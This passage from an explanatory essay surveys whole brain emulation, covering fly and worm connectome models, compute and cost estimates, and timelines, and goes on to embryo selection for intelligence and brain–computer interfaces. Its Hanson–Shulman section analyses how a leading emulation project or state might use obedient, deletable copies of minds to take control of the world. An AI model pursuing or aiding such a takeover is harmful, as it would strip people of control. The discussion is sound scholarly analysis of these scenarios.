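strength = (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × W

The sign depends on the neurotransmitter that the sending neuron probably uses. W is the same constant for every synapse in the brain, and was the only number fitted to data. It was chosen so that stimulating the sugar-sensing taste neurons 100 times a second drove MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

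The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, describe how the team stimulated or silenced particular neurons in the model, then compared the results with calcium imaging (which makes active neurons glow) and with the behaviour of real flies that had the same neurons switched on or off. Most of this work concerned two circuits, one for feeding and one for grooming the antennae. The score therefore measures how well the wiring predicts which neurons take part in two fairly simple behaviours. It does not measure how much of a fly's brain activity the model reproduces, or how well it predicts activity in courtship, flight or memory. The result is still striking, because the team could adjust only one number in the model and the predictions could easily have failed.

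The fly model is severely simplified. Its neurons stay silent until stimulated, it has no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine as simply excitatory. Whether it counts as an emulation depends on the definition. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), on the website for the *State of Brain Emulation 2025* report, define a minimal brain emulation as needing nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, at least simple point neurons and realistic timing. The fly model comes close to meeting this definition but is far from biologically faithful.

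Such a model looks much more alive when it has a body. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds equity, presented a fly brain model connected to a simulated body. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault has explained why such demonstrations are not uploaded flies. One reason is that FlyWire covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs. In NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that several teams use, separately engineered controllers produce the steps, so lifelike walking is mostly evidence about the controllers. A newer connectome, MaleCNS, which the Janelia research campus and its partners released in 2025, covers the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, about 166,000 neurons in all. Modellers can use it to replace some of the engineered control with circuits mapped from a real fly.

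Other models do better by fitting more parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from maps of the fly's visual system. They fixed the wiring and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. Its neurons developed responses that experimenters had already found in real flies, and the match depended on having the right wiring and knowing whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. This suggests that knowing what a circuit is for can fill in some of what the map leaves out. This method is harder to use on parts of the human brain that have no single, known task.

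### What the wiring leaves out

The worm shows that having a connectome does not guarantee a working emulation. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet Schons concedes that there is still no convincing digital worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the 300 neurons in fine detail and makes a simulated worm zigzag towards food. Both reproduce only a small part of what a real worm does.

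This is partly because few people have worked on it, with little money, and because a squirming worm is hard to record. But there is also direct evidence that the wiring alone is not enough. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, and recorded how more than 23,000 pairs of neurons influenced each other. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the anatomy, because many neurons communicate through chemicals released outside synapses.

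Synapses vary in strength, meaning how much they affect the next neuron, and a count of synapses only approximates this. A detailed model of a single neuron can have 50,000 adjustable parameters. On Schons's figures, a human brain would then have about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, a thousand times more than he estimates for the largest language models of 2025. Recordings cannot determine all of these values. Very different settings can produce the same activity, so a model may match every recording and still respond wrongly to a new input.

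Besides fast signals at synapses, brains use slower-acting chemicals, including dopamine, serotonin and hundreds of neuropeptides, which change how whole groups of neurons respond. Researchers have working fluorescent sensors for only 12 to 15 of them. Almost all current brain models leave these chemicals out or treat them crudely.

Experience changes synapses according to learning rules. Under one well-studied rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. The rules differ between types of synapse and depend on the chemical signals that the models omit. A scan can't reveal them, because it captures a single moment. Recordings of living animals might reveal them, but even the longest cover only a hundredth to a thousandth of the animal's life.

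For this reason most models have frozen weights, meaning that the connections keep the strengths they started with. Such a copy of a person might hold a conversation, but it could not form lasting memories or acquire a skill. Critics find much the same defect in language models. To reproduce human learning, researchers would have to understand it at least at the level of the synapse, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. This is a narrower problem than inventing a learning method from nothing, because they can study a working brain.

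In small animals, researchers can record and stimulate nearly every neuron. They cannot do this in a mouse, because light scatters too much to show single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Schons proposes training an AI system to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Researchers would record activity in many small blocks of brain and map the same blocks with their proteins labelled, and the system would learn how activity corresponds to structure. It would then predict the behaviour of neurons that nobody had recorded.

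Some evidence supports this. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. The MICrONS consortium has also produced the first large data set that pairs activity with wiring, recording about 75,000 neurons in a mouse and mapping the surrounding cubic millimetre at a cost of about $100 million. Schons measures the data required in cubic millimetres of brain multiplied by hours of recording, and he does not know whether a working prototype would take 100 of these units or 10,000. He calls the whole approach speculative. Work on worms hints that the requirement could be large. When Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the activity of worm neurons, the forecasts held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds. On the trend they measured, extending the forecasts to 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms instead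 of 284. However, their networks did not use the worm's wiring, and including it should reduce the amount of data needed.

Without such data, modellers of mammalian brains have had to guess how neurons connect. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland built a model of a piece of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14 billion synapses. The model also simulates short-lived changes in synaptic strength. But its programmers placed most connections by rule, wherever two neurons came close enough, and then pruned them to match average densities. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting connections are realistic only statistically. This objection is decisive for emulation, because averaging discards the details in which two people's memories presumably differ.

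### Running the model

Existing computers can already run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips also used to train AI). The group based the density of connections between regions on an MRI scan of Feng's own brain. Simulating five minutes of activity took about ten hours, or 120 times longer than real time. The simulation tested the hardware but did not copy Feng's brain, because each point in an MRI scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons.

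Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model running in real time needs about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. A computer at that speed would perform as many operations in 24 days as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The estimate is uncertain because it implies around 10<sup>8</sup> operations per neuron per second, whereas Schons allows for 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>7</sup>, which would lower the total to between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The mouse figures on the website and in the full report differ by a similar factor, with 5–10 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in one and about 10<sup>14</sup> in the other.

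The level of detail affects the estimate far more than these discrepancies do. The more detailed model in the 2025 report divides each neuron into five compartments. The roadmap's level 5 assumes a much finer division, and its figure of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s is a thousand times higher. If faithful emulation requires a level of detail between levels 5 and 7, as Schons believes, the commonly quoted 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s is probably too low.

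For the simpler models, memory and communication are now greater constraints than arithmetic. A human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, mostly to store synapses. The best GPUs of 2025 had 288 gigabytes each, so holding the model would take roughly 3,500 to 10,000 of them, however fast they were. A neuron on one chip may connect to thousands of neurons on others, and its signals must arrive within about a millisecond of simulated time. This communication causes most of the slowdown in Feng's simulation. A Japanese model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time on an older supercomputer.

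Schons expects demand for AI chips to solve the hardware problem without any effort from neuroscientists. This is plausible for models with simple neurons, because AI developers also need fast memory and fast links between chips. It is much less certain for models close to level 7.

### Whether neurons are the right level

Richard Jones, the physicist who considers emulation infeasible, thinks an emulation would have to model the brain's molecules. Engineers design computers so that programs depend only on ones and zeros, not on the exact motion of electrons in the chip, so another machine can copy what a computer does without simulating its physics. Jones argues that there was no selection pressure for the brain to evolve such a separation, and that molecules inside the cell carry out much of the processing themselves. If he is right, emulation would require the 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s in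 the last row of the roadmap's table, which is beyond any computer that engineers know how to build.

Sandberg and Bostrom stated the opposite assumption in 2008 and called it scale separation. It holds that at some level, larger events follow their own rules and finer details affect them only on average. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that this separation would occur somewhere between levels 4 and 6.

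There is a good argument against the most extreme version of Jones's view. Molecules in a warm cell jostle constantly, and cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks. People keep their memories and personalities, so neither can depend on where each molecule is. Averages of many molecules can still matter, though, especially for learning. Larval zebrafish, for instance, need to make new proteins to stay used to a repeated stimulus for long. Shiu's fly model leaves out nearly all of this chemistry and still predicts what happens in the seconds after a taste of sugar. A model of the same kind might imitate a person well for a few minutes and then drift away from the original, because chemistry missing from the model would have begun to change the person's synapses.

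The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that more detail would solve the problem. Thinking involves operations on mental representations such as beliefs and concepts, and a map of neurons doesn't show what represents what. On this view, emulating a brain requires a different kind of description, which better microscopes won't provide.

Defenders answer that copying does not require understanding. An engineer can duplicate the contents of a memory chip without knowing which program it holds, and the program will still run. But the engineer knows that only the stored charges matter, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the brain. Researchers would have to discover what matters by building copies and testing them against the originals, first in animals. In one proposed test, experts compare recordings of a real animal with its virtual counterpart and try to tell them apart. They can do so easily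 with every existing model.

### When emulation might arrive

In the most detailed recent forecast, Schons thinks a faithful emulation of an insect or larval fish is possible within three to eight years of starting work, for $100 million or more. His budget covers about 50 animals, each recorded and then mapped, but he leaves the lines for learning and chemical signalling blank because he has no idea what they would cost. The total is best read as a minimum because it omits these, the hardest parts of the problem.

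For larger brains he gives two scenarios:

| Scenario | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Mid-2030s | Late 2040s |
| Conservative | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

The optimistic dates assume generous funding at every step, no major setbacks, software that takes over proofreading, and AI that can infer the behaviour of neurons from their structure. If that inference fails, whole-brain recording would be needed, which Schons expects to take 20 to 50 years for the mouse and perhaps centuries for people, if it is possible at all. For the last step, from mouse to human, he reasons that costs must fall a thousandfold because a human brain is about a thousand times larger. That takes ten halvings, or 20 years at one halving every two years. It could take less than ten years if costs fell as fast as those of DNA sequencing once did. His optimistic estimate for this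 step is between the two, at about 13 years.

These are one person's judgements, and he wrote the guide partly to attract money and talent to the field. In 2014 Sandberg took a less personal approach with a Monte Carlo model, a program that draws the unknown quantities at random many times and produces a spread of dates. Its inputs included the level of detail needed and the future growth of computing power. The inputs still involve guesswork, and the roadmap's hardware dates range from 2019 to 2111 depending on the level of detail alone.

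The order of events is easier to predict than the dates. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and scanning a human brain would require an industry. Before anyone built that industry, there would almost certainly be convincing emulations of worms and flies, and then of a mouse. Even in the optimistic scenario, the mouse emulation comes more than ten years before the first human one. AI could shorten that interval, as it has already shortened proofreading, but microscopes would still have to image 1.2 litres of tissue.

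## What would follow the first human brain emulation

A faithful emulation of a person would be no smarter than that person, so the first success would not by itself produce a superintelligence. But the emulated mind would be a file, which its owners could copy, alter, restore to an earlier version or run faster than a biological brain. They could also set the copies to work on better emulations.

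### What copying adds

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an emulation's owners could get more work from it without learning anything new about intelligence. Because people work far better at some hours than at others, the owners could save the emulation's state when it was sharpest, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman guesses that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

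Training offers more because its gains accumulate. Researchers could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, and copy the best one for the next round. They could also change the brain model in ways that imitate drugs, surgery or different genes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a rare success would make up for many failures because the owners could copy the improved mind. These methods would involve deleting minds on a vast scale. Shulman's "superorganisms" are groups of copies that accept deletion to serve shared aims.

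People disagree about how far these steps would lead. In a 2008 comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky called a world of emulations "just more of the same but faster". Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the brain's messy architecture would limit how far and how quickly emulations could be improved. Neither thinks progress would end there. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could make an emulation run a thousand times more cheaply without driving it mad would know enough to upgrade it. Eth expects emulations to build de novo AI, which doesn't have the brain's constraints. The emulation route to superintelligence may therefore end with emulations programming an AI from scratch.

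### Which technology matures last

Whether computing power, brain scanning or brain modelling is the last to mature will determine when the first emulation arrives and, to a large extent, what happens next.

Suppose that the first emulation needs a $1 billion computer, and that the price of computing halves every two years. If the computer is the last piece to arrive, a billion dollars buys one emulation at first and two emulations two years later. Slower versions would have run earlier. The economist James Miller, who took part in the 2008 debate, imagined a first emulation that needs ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one, on computers rented at off-peak hours. He expected the public to know for years that cheap emulations were coming. If instead the brain model arrives twenty years after the computer, there is a hardware overhang, as in the algorithmic case. Prices have halved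 ten times by then, so the same billion dollars runs 1,024 emulations on the first day, or a smaller number at higher speed.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimated how likely computing, scanning and neuroscience were to become ready in each possible order. Each of its 100,000 runs randomly drew a level of detail for the emulation, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future price curve for computing that eventually flattens, and a start date for serious scanning research within the next 30 years. Scanning then took about a decade, give or take a decade, while the time for neuroscience varied much more widely. The emulation arrived when all three were ready.

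Hardware came last in 56% of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With an older set of data on computing prices, the figures changed to 32%, 51% and 17%. When Sandberg assumed plain exponential growth in computing, which fitted the long-run trend but not its recent acceleration, the median date moved from 2064 to 2115 and hardware nearly always came last. Because the results vary this much and the model rests on Sandberg's own guesses, we cannot use it to determine which order is more likely.

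Its more useful result is that the number of early emulations depends heavily on which technology arrives last. Sandberg calculated how many emulations $1 million could run on the day the first one arrived. When hardware came last, $1 million could run at most one emulation, and as little as a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, it could typically run up to about 1,000, with a long tail into the billions and beyond. He was unsure how seriously to take that tail, which would occur only if the brain turned out to be unexpectedly simple after a long period of cheap computing.

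The amount of warning also depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is hardware, animal emulations would warn everyone that human emulation is coming. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough could come after most people had dismissed the field for decades. If it is scanning, the world might get enormous numbers of copies of very few people.

Progress since 2014 suggests that modelling will arrive late. Computers can already run networks with as many simplified neurons as a human brain, though slowly, but nobody has built a convincing emulation of a worm. A sudden advance in modelling would not produce a human emulation overnight, because somebody would first have to scan a person's brain. If faithful models turn out to need the chemistry inside each neuron, powerful enough hardware could be the last requirement met.

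### Hanson and Shulman

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman argued about what would follow the first human brain emulation. Both expected emulations to speed up the whole economy enormously, but they disagreed about whether the leading project could use its head start to gain control of everything else.

Hanson's post, "Emulations Go Foom", takes "foom" from the debaters' word for runaway improvement. He reasoned that dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their failures. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the winner could hardly be much more than a year ahead. The winner would then cut costs, easily by several orders of magnitude at first and with much more difficulty later. It would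 start selling emulations once they cost less than human wages. Customers and regulators would take months or years to adjust. Meanwhile, rivals would copy what they could, and most of the gains would come from thousands of small improvements that no single firm could keep to itself. A leading nation might dominate the world, but no more than Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, started from the moment when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a hired one. From then on, the project no longer needs to recruit experts, and computing hardware is its only limit. He described its progress with three quantities: s, the researcher-years of work done so far on emulation design; h, the hardware available; and e, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s rises. Then

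ds/dt = h × e(s)

Suppose a project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of work and runs 1,000 emulated researchers, and that each doubling of accumulated research doubles how much research the same hardware can do. Knowledge, measured in researcher-years, then grows at 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. If a government provides a hundred times as much hardware, the doubling time falls to about 25 days.

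In Shulman's equation, raising hardware (h) to ten times the level needed for steady doubling, and holding it there, takes the project through the same history in less time. Software doubles faster, but still at a steady rate, which isn't quite the "immediate explosion" he wrote would follow. The doublings get progressively shorter only if e grows faster than s. Even so, a 25-day doubling time would be alarming. The equation also treats 100,000 researchers working for a month as equal to 1,000 working for eight years, so it doesn't account for experiments that take time or for people who duplicate each other's work.

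Hanson objected that Shulman had overlooked opportunity cost. If the leader keeps an emulated engineer for its own research, it gives up the rent that somebody else would have paid, so the labour isn't free. Shulman answered that selling would give away the design, and with it a monopoly worth far more than the rent. But he had also suggested that a secretive project could earn money from emulations that write music and games and never leave its computers. A project could rent out engineers in the same way, which weakens his answer.

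Shulman had a stronger case on secrecy. Hanson's best evidence for leaks was that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees, which is true but doesn't show how fast the leaks happen. Shulman pointed to companies and armies that have kept technical secrets for months or years. Even a short delay matters if progress is quick enough. If efficiency doubles every year, a leader one year ahead is twice as efficient as its nearest rival, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 4,096 times as efficient. So Hanson's one-year lead is harmless only if the easy efficiency gains run out soon, as he believed they would.

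Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about how the copies would behave and who would control them. Hanson doubted that copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and he thought that firms would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power. Shulman imagined a state that scans only loyal experts, tests their copies exhaustively, and restores them from saved files before their views can drift. He thought it absurd that any government would leave such a project in private hands. Hanson replied that cheap labour is nothing like a nuclear weapon, and that planning for total war tends to bring it about.

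Shulman's strongest argument came a day later, in a post about eviction. He imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, working on a company's servers. A new programming language makes them obsolete, and copies of Bob, who knows it, will do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and face deletion, as nearly every other emulation soon may. Hanson's economy stays peaceful only if they accept this. But if owners can make millions of minds accept deletion, Shulman argued, one owner could also use such obedient minds to take over. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because thousands of owners might each control their own copies without anyone controlling them all. The argument does show that Hanson could not dismiss loyal copies as a fantasy and still rely on their obedience.

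### What an emulation would cost to run

Neither side had figures for the price of an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives one author's rough estimates. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 helped with them and wrote most of the appendices that contain the calculations. The estimates are in H100s, Nvidia AI chips that rent for about $2 an hour each.

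The calculation starts from the commonly quoted figure of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, which assumes that each neuron is modeled as five compartments. A brain has about 170 trillion synapses. Updating each one 10,000 times a second, at 8 operations per update, takes 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, which is 98% of the total. Most of this computation is wasted, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second and almost every update changes nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives would need about 100 operations per synapse per second instead of 80,000. The neurons must still be updated constantly and the chips must exchange signals, so this method would reduce the total computation by an estimated factor of 10 to 50, with 25 as the central figure.

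Long-term learning roughly doubles the starting figure, to 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Dividing by 25 gives 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, or about 9,000 H100s. (The memo has about 5,000, apparently because it counts the benefit of lower-precision arithmetic twice.)

The correction makes little difference to the price, because memory is again the tighter limit. The computer must store every synapse, active or not, which takes about 3.5 petabytes with learning included. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 44,000 of them. The author reaches lower figures by deleting the weakest synapses, a method nobody has tested in a realistic brain simulation.

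| Case | Saving in arithmetic | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, no synapses deleted | 10-fold | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | 25-fold | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | 50-fold | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

With 288-gigabyte chips, the central case would need only about 7,000, though at a higher rent per chip.

The emulation's speed depends on how quickly the chips can finish each step. Each step simulates a tenth of a millisecond, so at five times human speed the chips have 20 microseconds per step. Updating the neurons takes 11 of those, leaving 9 for everything else. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. The author therefore gives five times human speed as the maximum for 20,000 chips. That looks generous, since the corrected total of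 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would allow only about twice human speed. More chips would help but would add to the cost.

Earlier writers assumed much larger speed-ups. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think 1,000 times faster than people, and Shulman asked in 2008 what an emulation could do with a hundred years of study in eight hours, a speed-up of about 110,000 times. At that rate, a simulated millisecond, roughly the time signals have to get from one neuron to another, lasts 9 nanoseconds. Light travels less than three metres in that time, so a computer that fills a hall could not run an emulation that fast.

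On these figures, an hour of emulated work costs between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026, estimated in the memo to be equivalent to 40 million H100s, could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of those chips could run 20. Neither Shulman's army of millions nor Hanson's market would be possible, since both begin when an emulation costs less than a wage. The consequences of an emulation made today would be much the same as in the case where hardware comes last.

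But nobody can emulate a human brain yet, and Schons's optimistic date for doing so is the late 2040s. If prices halve every two years until then, the cost of running an emulation would fall from $40,000 an hour to about $40, and the first emulated engineer would be cheaper than a hired one from the start, as Shulman supposed. This assumes that memory gets cheaper as fast as arithmetic, which it may not. Hanson's easy savings would have a similar effect at any date, because a 100- to 1,000-fold reduction in cost is enough.

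Simpler neuron models would allow higher speeds but barely lower the hardware rent, because synapses take up most of the memory. More detailed models could make emulation impossible for now, because the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for finely divided neurons would take about 77 million H100s, nearly twice the world's supply.

The largest saving might come from distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The memo cites researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that the brain's cognitive work requires 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. About eight H100s could supply that for $16 an hour, if the memory requirement shrank to match. According to the memo, distillation could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but probably not how their beliefs and memories develop over years. Producing the training data for that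 might require running the full emulation for years.

An emulation would also compete with AI models. The 20,000 chips that run one person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Hanson explicitly left other kinds of machine intelligence out of his scenario. With capable AI already on the market, anyone who wanted millions of cheap, identical, tireless researchers would turn to AI first. Much of what Hanson and Shulman said about copying, leaks and loyalty would then apply to AI models before it applied to emulations.

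### Spillover into neuromorphic AI

Bostrom expected attempts at emulation to produce neuromorphic AI first. A forum post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, claims that solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problem would mainly advance AI. Eth adds that the programmers of neuromorphic AI could fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain with their own algorithms, and would probably need less computing power.

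The history of AI gives this limited support. The 2026 memo sorts 20 major innovations in neural networks by how much they drew on neuroscience. Two drew on it heavily: the idea of a neural network, and the convolutional networks that made computer vision work. Five have a weak connection and 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In some of the weak cases, the AI research came before the neuroscience. Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from errors in prediction, in 1988, and neuroscientists found dopamine signals that matched it nearly a decade later.

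From this record, the author guesses that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of progress in AI. An extra $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Since 7% of 3% is about 0.2%, this would bring AI forward by less than a day for each year of progress. The author also considers a 20% chance per decade of a sudden discovery about the brain that saves AI five years, which raises neuroscience's contribution to 10% and the gain to between two and three days.

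Averages like these are a poor guide to the danger the forum post describes. A one-in-five chance of a five-year jump is serious even if any single grant barely affects it. Past experience may also mislead, because neuroscientists have never had the working account of the brain's learning rules that a full emulation needs. If today's AI lacks the brain's ability to learn continually and from few examples, the hardest part of emulation is also the part AI developers would most want. One commenter mostly agreed with the post but thought mapping connectomes could do more good than harm.

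Such a discovery would probably come from research on mice. Emulating a person would still require scanning a human brain, which by the memo's estimate would take about 16,000 microscopes running for a year, even with faster optics than anyone now uses for this work. By contrast, a programmer could try out a new learning rule within hours of thinking of it.

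## Enhanced human brains, brain–computer interfaces and organisations

The other routes on Bostrom's list start from living people, who already have the general intelligence that a machine route must build or copy. These routes differ in how much they could increase that intelligence and how long that would take.

### Choosing among embryos

Fertility doctors often create several embryos and implant one. Companies now offer to sequence a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Parents who want an intelligent child can then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain in IQ over a random choice is

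gain = i(n) × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, r is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, and i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also says that the variation within a family and the score's accuracy within it determine how well selection works.

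Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the gains by simulating 10 million couples. They assumed a genetic score that predicts perfectly (r = 1) and a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, a figure that the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls cautious. Under these assumptions, the best of ten embryos would average 11.5 points above a random one. The table applies the formula to other numbers of embryos and compares the 2014 assumptions with one company's 2026 claims.

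| Embryos | i(n) | Gain, 2014 assumptions | Gain, 2026 company claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.1 |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only doubles the gain, and a typical treatment cycle yields about five.

Nucleus Genomics advertised a difference of 14 IQ points in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Without the scores, parents would on average get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the gain from selection is about 7 points. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated the gain at about 3 points.

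Nucleus says its score accounts for 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, which makes r about 0.44. Siblings' IQs correlate at roughly 0.5, so s is about 10.6 points, and the formula gives the advertised gain. The arithmetic is correct, but the 19% is open to question. It comes from about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database whose reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. Such a short test is noisy, so the company adjusts its result upwards to estimate the link with underlying ability. When people retake the test, their two results correlate at about 0.6. If the adjustment is based on that correlation, the score explained only about 12% of the variance in people's actual results. The adjustment is reasonable if the errors are random and the test measures general ability rather than just skill at verbal and numerical puzzles.

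According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, some early scores partly reflected genes that happened to be common in prosperous families. Comparing siblings removes most of this error because they share a household. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found that scores for cognitive traits predict less well between siblings than between strangers. The size of the drop is still disputed. For one commercial score in the UK Biobank, the correlation fell by only about an eighth. The scores are also less reliable for people whose ancestry is not European, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, because most of the training data comes from Europeans.

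Even a score that works on average predicts one child's intelligence poorly. With a correlation of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two siblings would be the more intelligent about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A real average gain is therefore consistent with the American advertising industry watchdog's recommendation that Nucleus stop implying it can identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that such screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it yet.

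Much of the gain is lost during treatment, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated that choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic score then available could add about 3 IQ points in theory, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points in two real groups of patients. If the same proportion were lost today, Nucleus's 7 points would shrink to between 1 and 1.6. For comparison, average IQ test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Suggested causes include better nutrition, smaller families and less lead in the air.

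### Iterated selection and editing

Repeating the selection would add far more. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, a laboratory would breed several generations without anyone being born in between:

1. Sequence a group of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm into new embryos.
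4. Repeat, and implant embryos only from the last round.

Ten rounds of selecting the best of ten embryos would take up to five years. If each round added 11.5 IQ points, the total gain would be 115. This is best treated as an upper limit, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and a score fitted to living people may not work for combinations of genes that no living person has. IQ is also a ranking of people against one another, so an IQ of 215 has no clear meaning. Bostrom himself claims, according to the summary in *SRG 4*, that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

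It is doubtful that such people would be superintelligent. One participant in that reading group imagined someone three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann, and pointed out that this person still could not be an expert in every field at once, because a lifetime is too short to learn them all.

The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have bred mice this way. Conception, a start-up whose backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman, is trying to turn human blood cells into eggs. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes this work as early-stage research. *Iterated embryo selection* cites an older forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, which gave 2033 as the median date for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Iterated selection would need the process to work reliably ten times in a row. It would also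 need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. In surveys, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom note that attitudes to in vitro fertilisation were similar before the first birth in 1978 and improved quickly afterwards.

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so its gains would not depend on the number of embryos. *Embryo editing* uses the strongest variant from a 2015 study, which raises IQ by about half a point. Correcting that one variant would gain about as much as the whole selection process did in Branwen's patient groups. Further edits could add to the gain, but most variants have smaller effects, and each edit risks damaging DNA elsewhere. More fundamentally, a variant can predict intelligence merely because it sits near the one that affects it. Selection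 works with either variant, but editing the wrong one would not raise intelligence. The first children known to have come from edited embryos, twins born in China in 2018, had changes to a single gene, whereas raising intelligence substantially would take changes to dozens or hundreds.

### The delay while children grow up

A child from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027, turn 22 in 2049 and perhaps finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. If the stem-cell step for iterated selection worked perfectly in 2033 and a project began at once, ten rounds would end in 2038 and the children would be born in 2039. They would turn 22 in 2061, more than a decade after Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation.

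Another participant in the reading group restated Good's argument with people in place of machines, and the same delay weakens this version. At 25 years per generation, four rounds take a century, while a machine that needs a month to produce its successor gets through four rounds in four months.

### Brain–computer interfaces

An implant in an adult would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Brain–computer interfaces record the electrical activity of neurons and turn it into commands, or stimulate neurons to send signals into the brain. Doctors use stimulation to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and researchers have used recording to let paralysed people write, speak and move robot arms.

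In 2023 a team at Stanford University decoded the attempted speech of a paralysed woman at 62 words a minute from 128 electrodes, with about one word in four wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5% accuracy with 256 electrodes, at about half that speed. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, uses 1,024 electrodes, though many of the threads carrying them slipped out of place in its first patient. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. These devices restore some abilities lost to illness or injury, but none lets a healthy person communicate faster than by talking.

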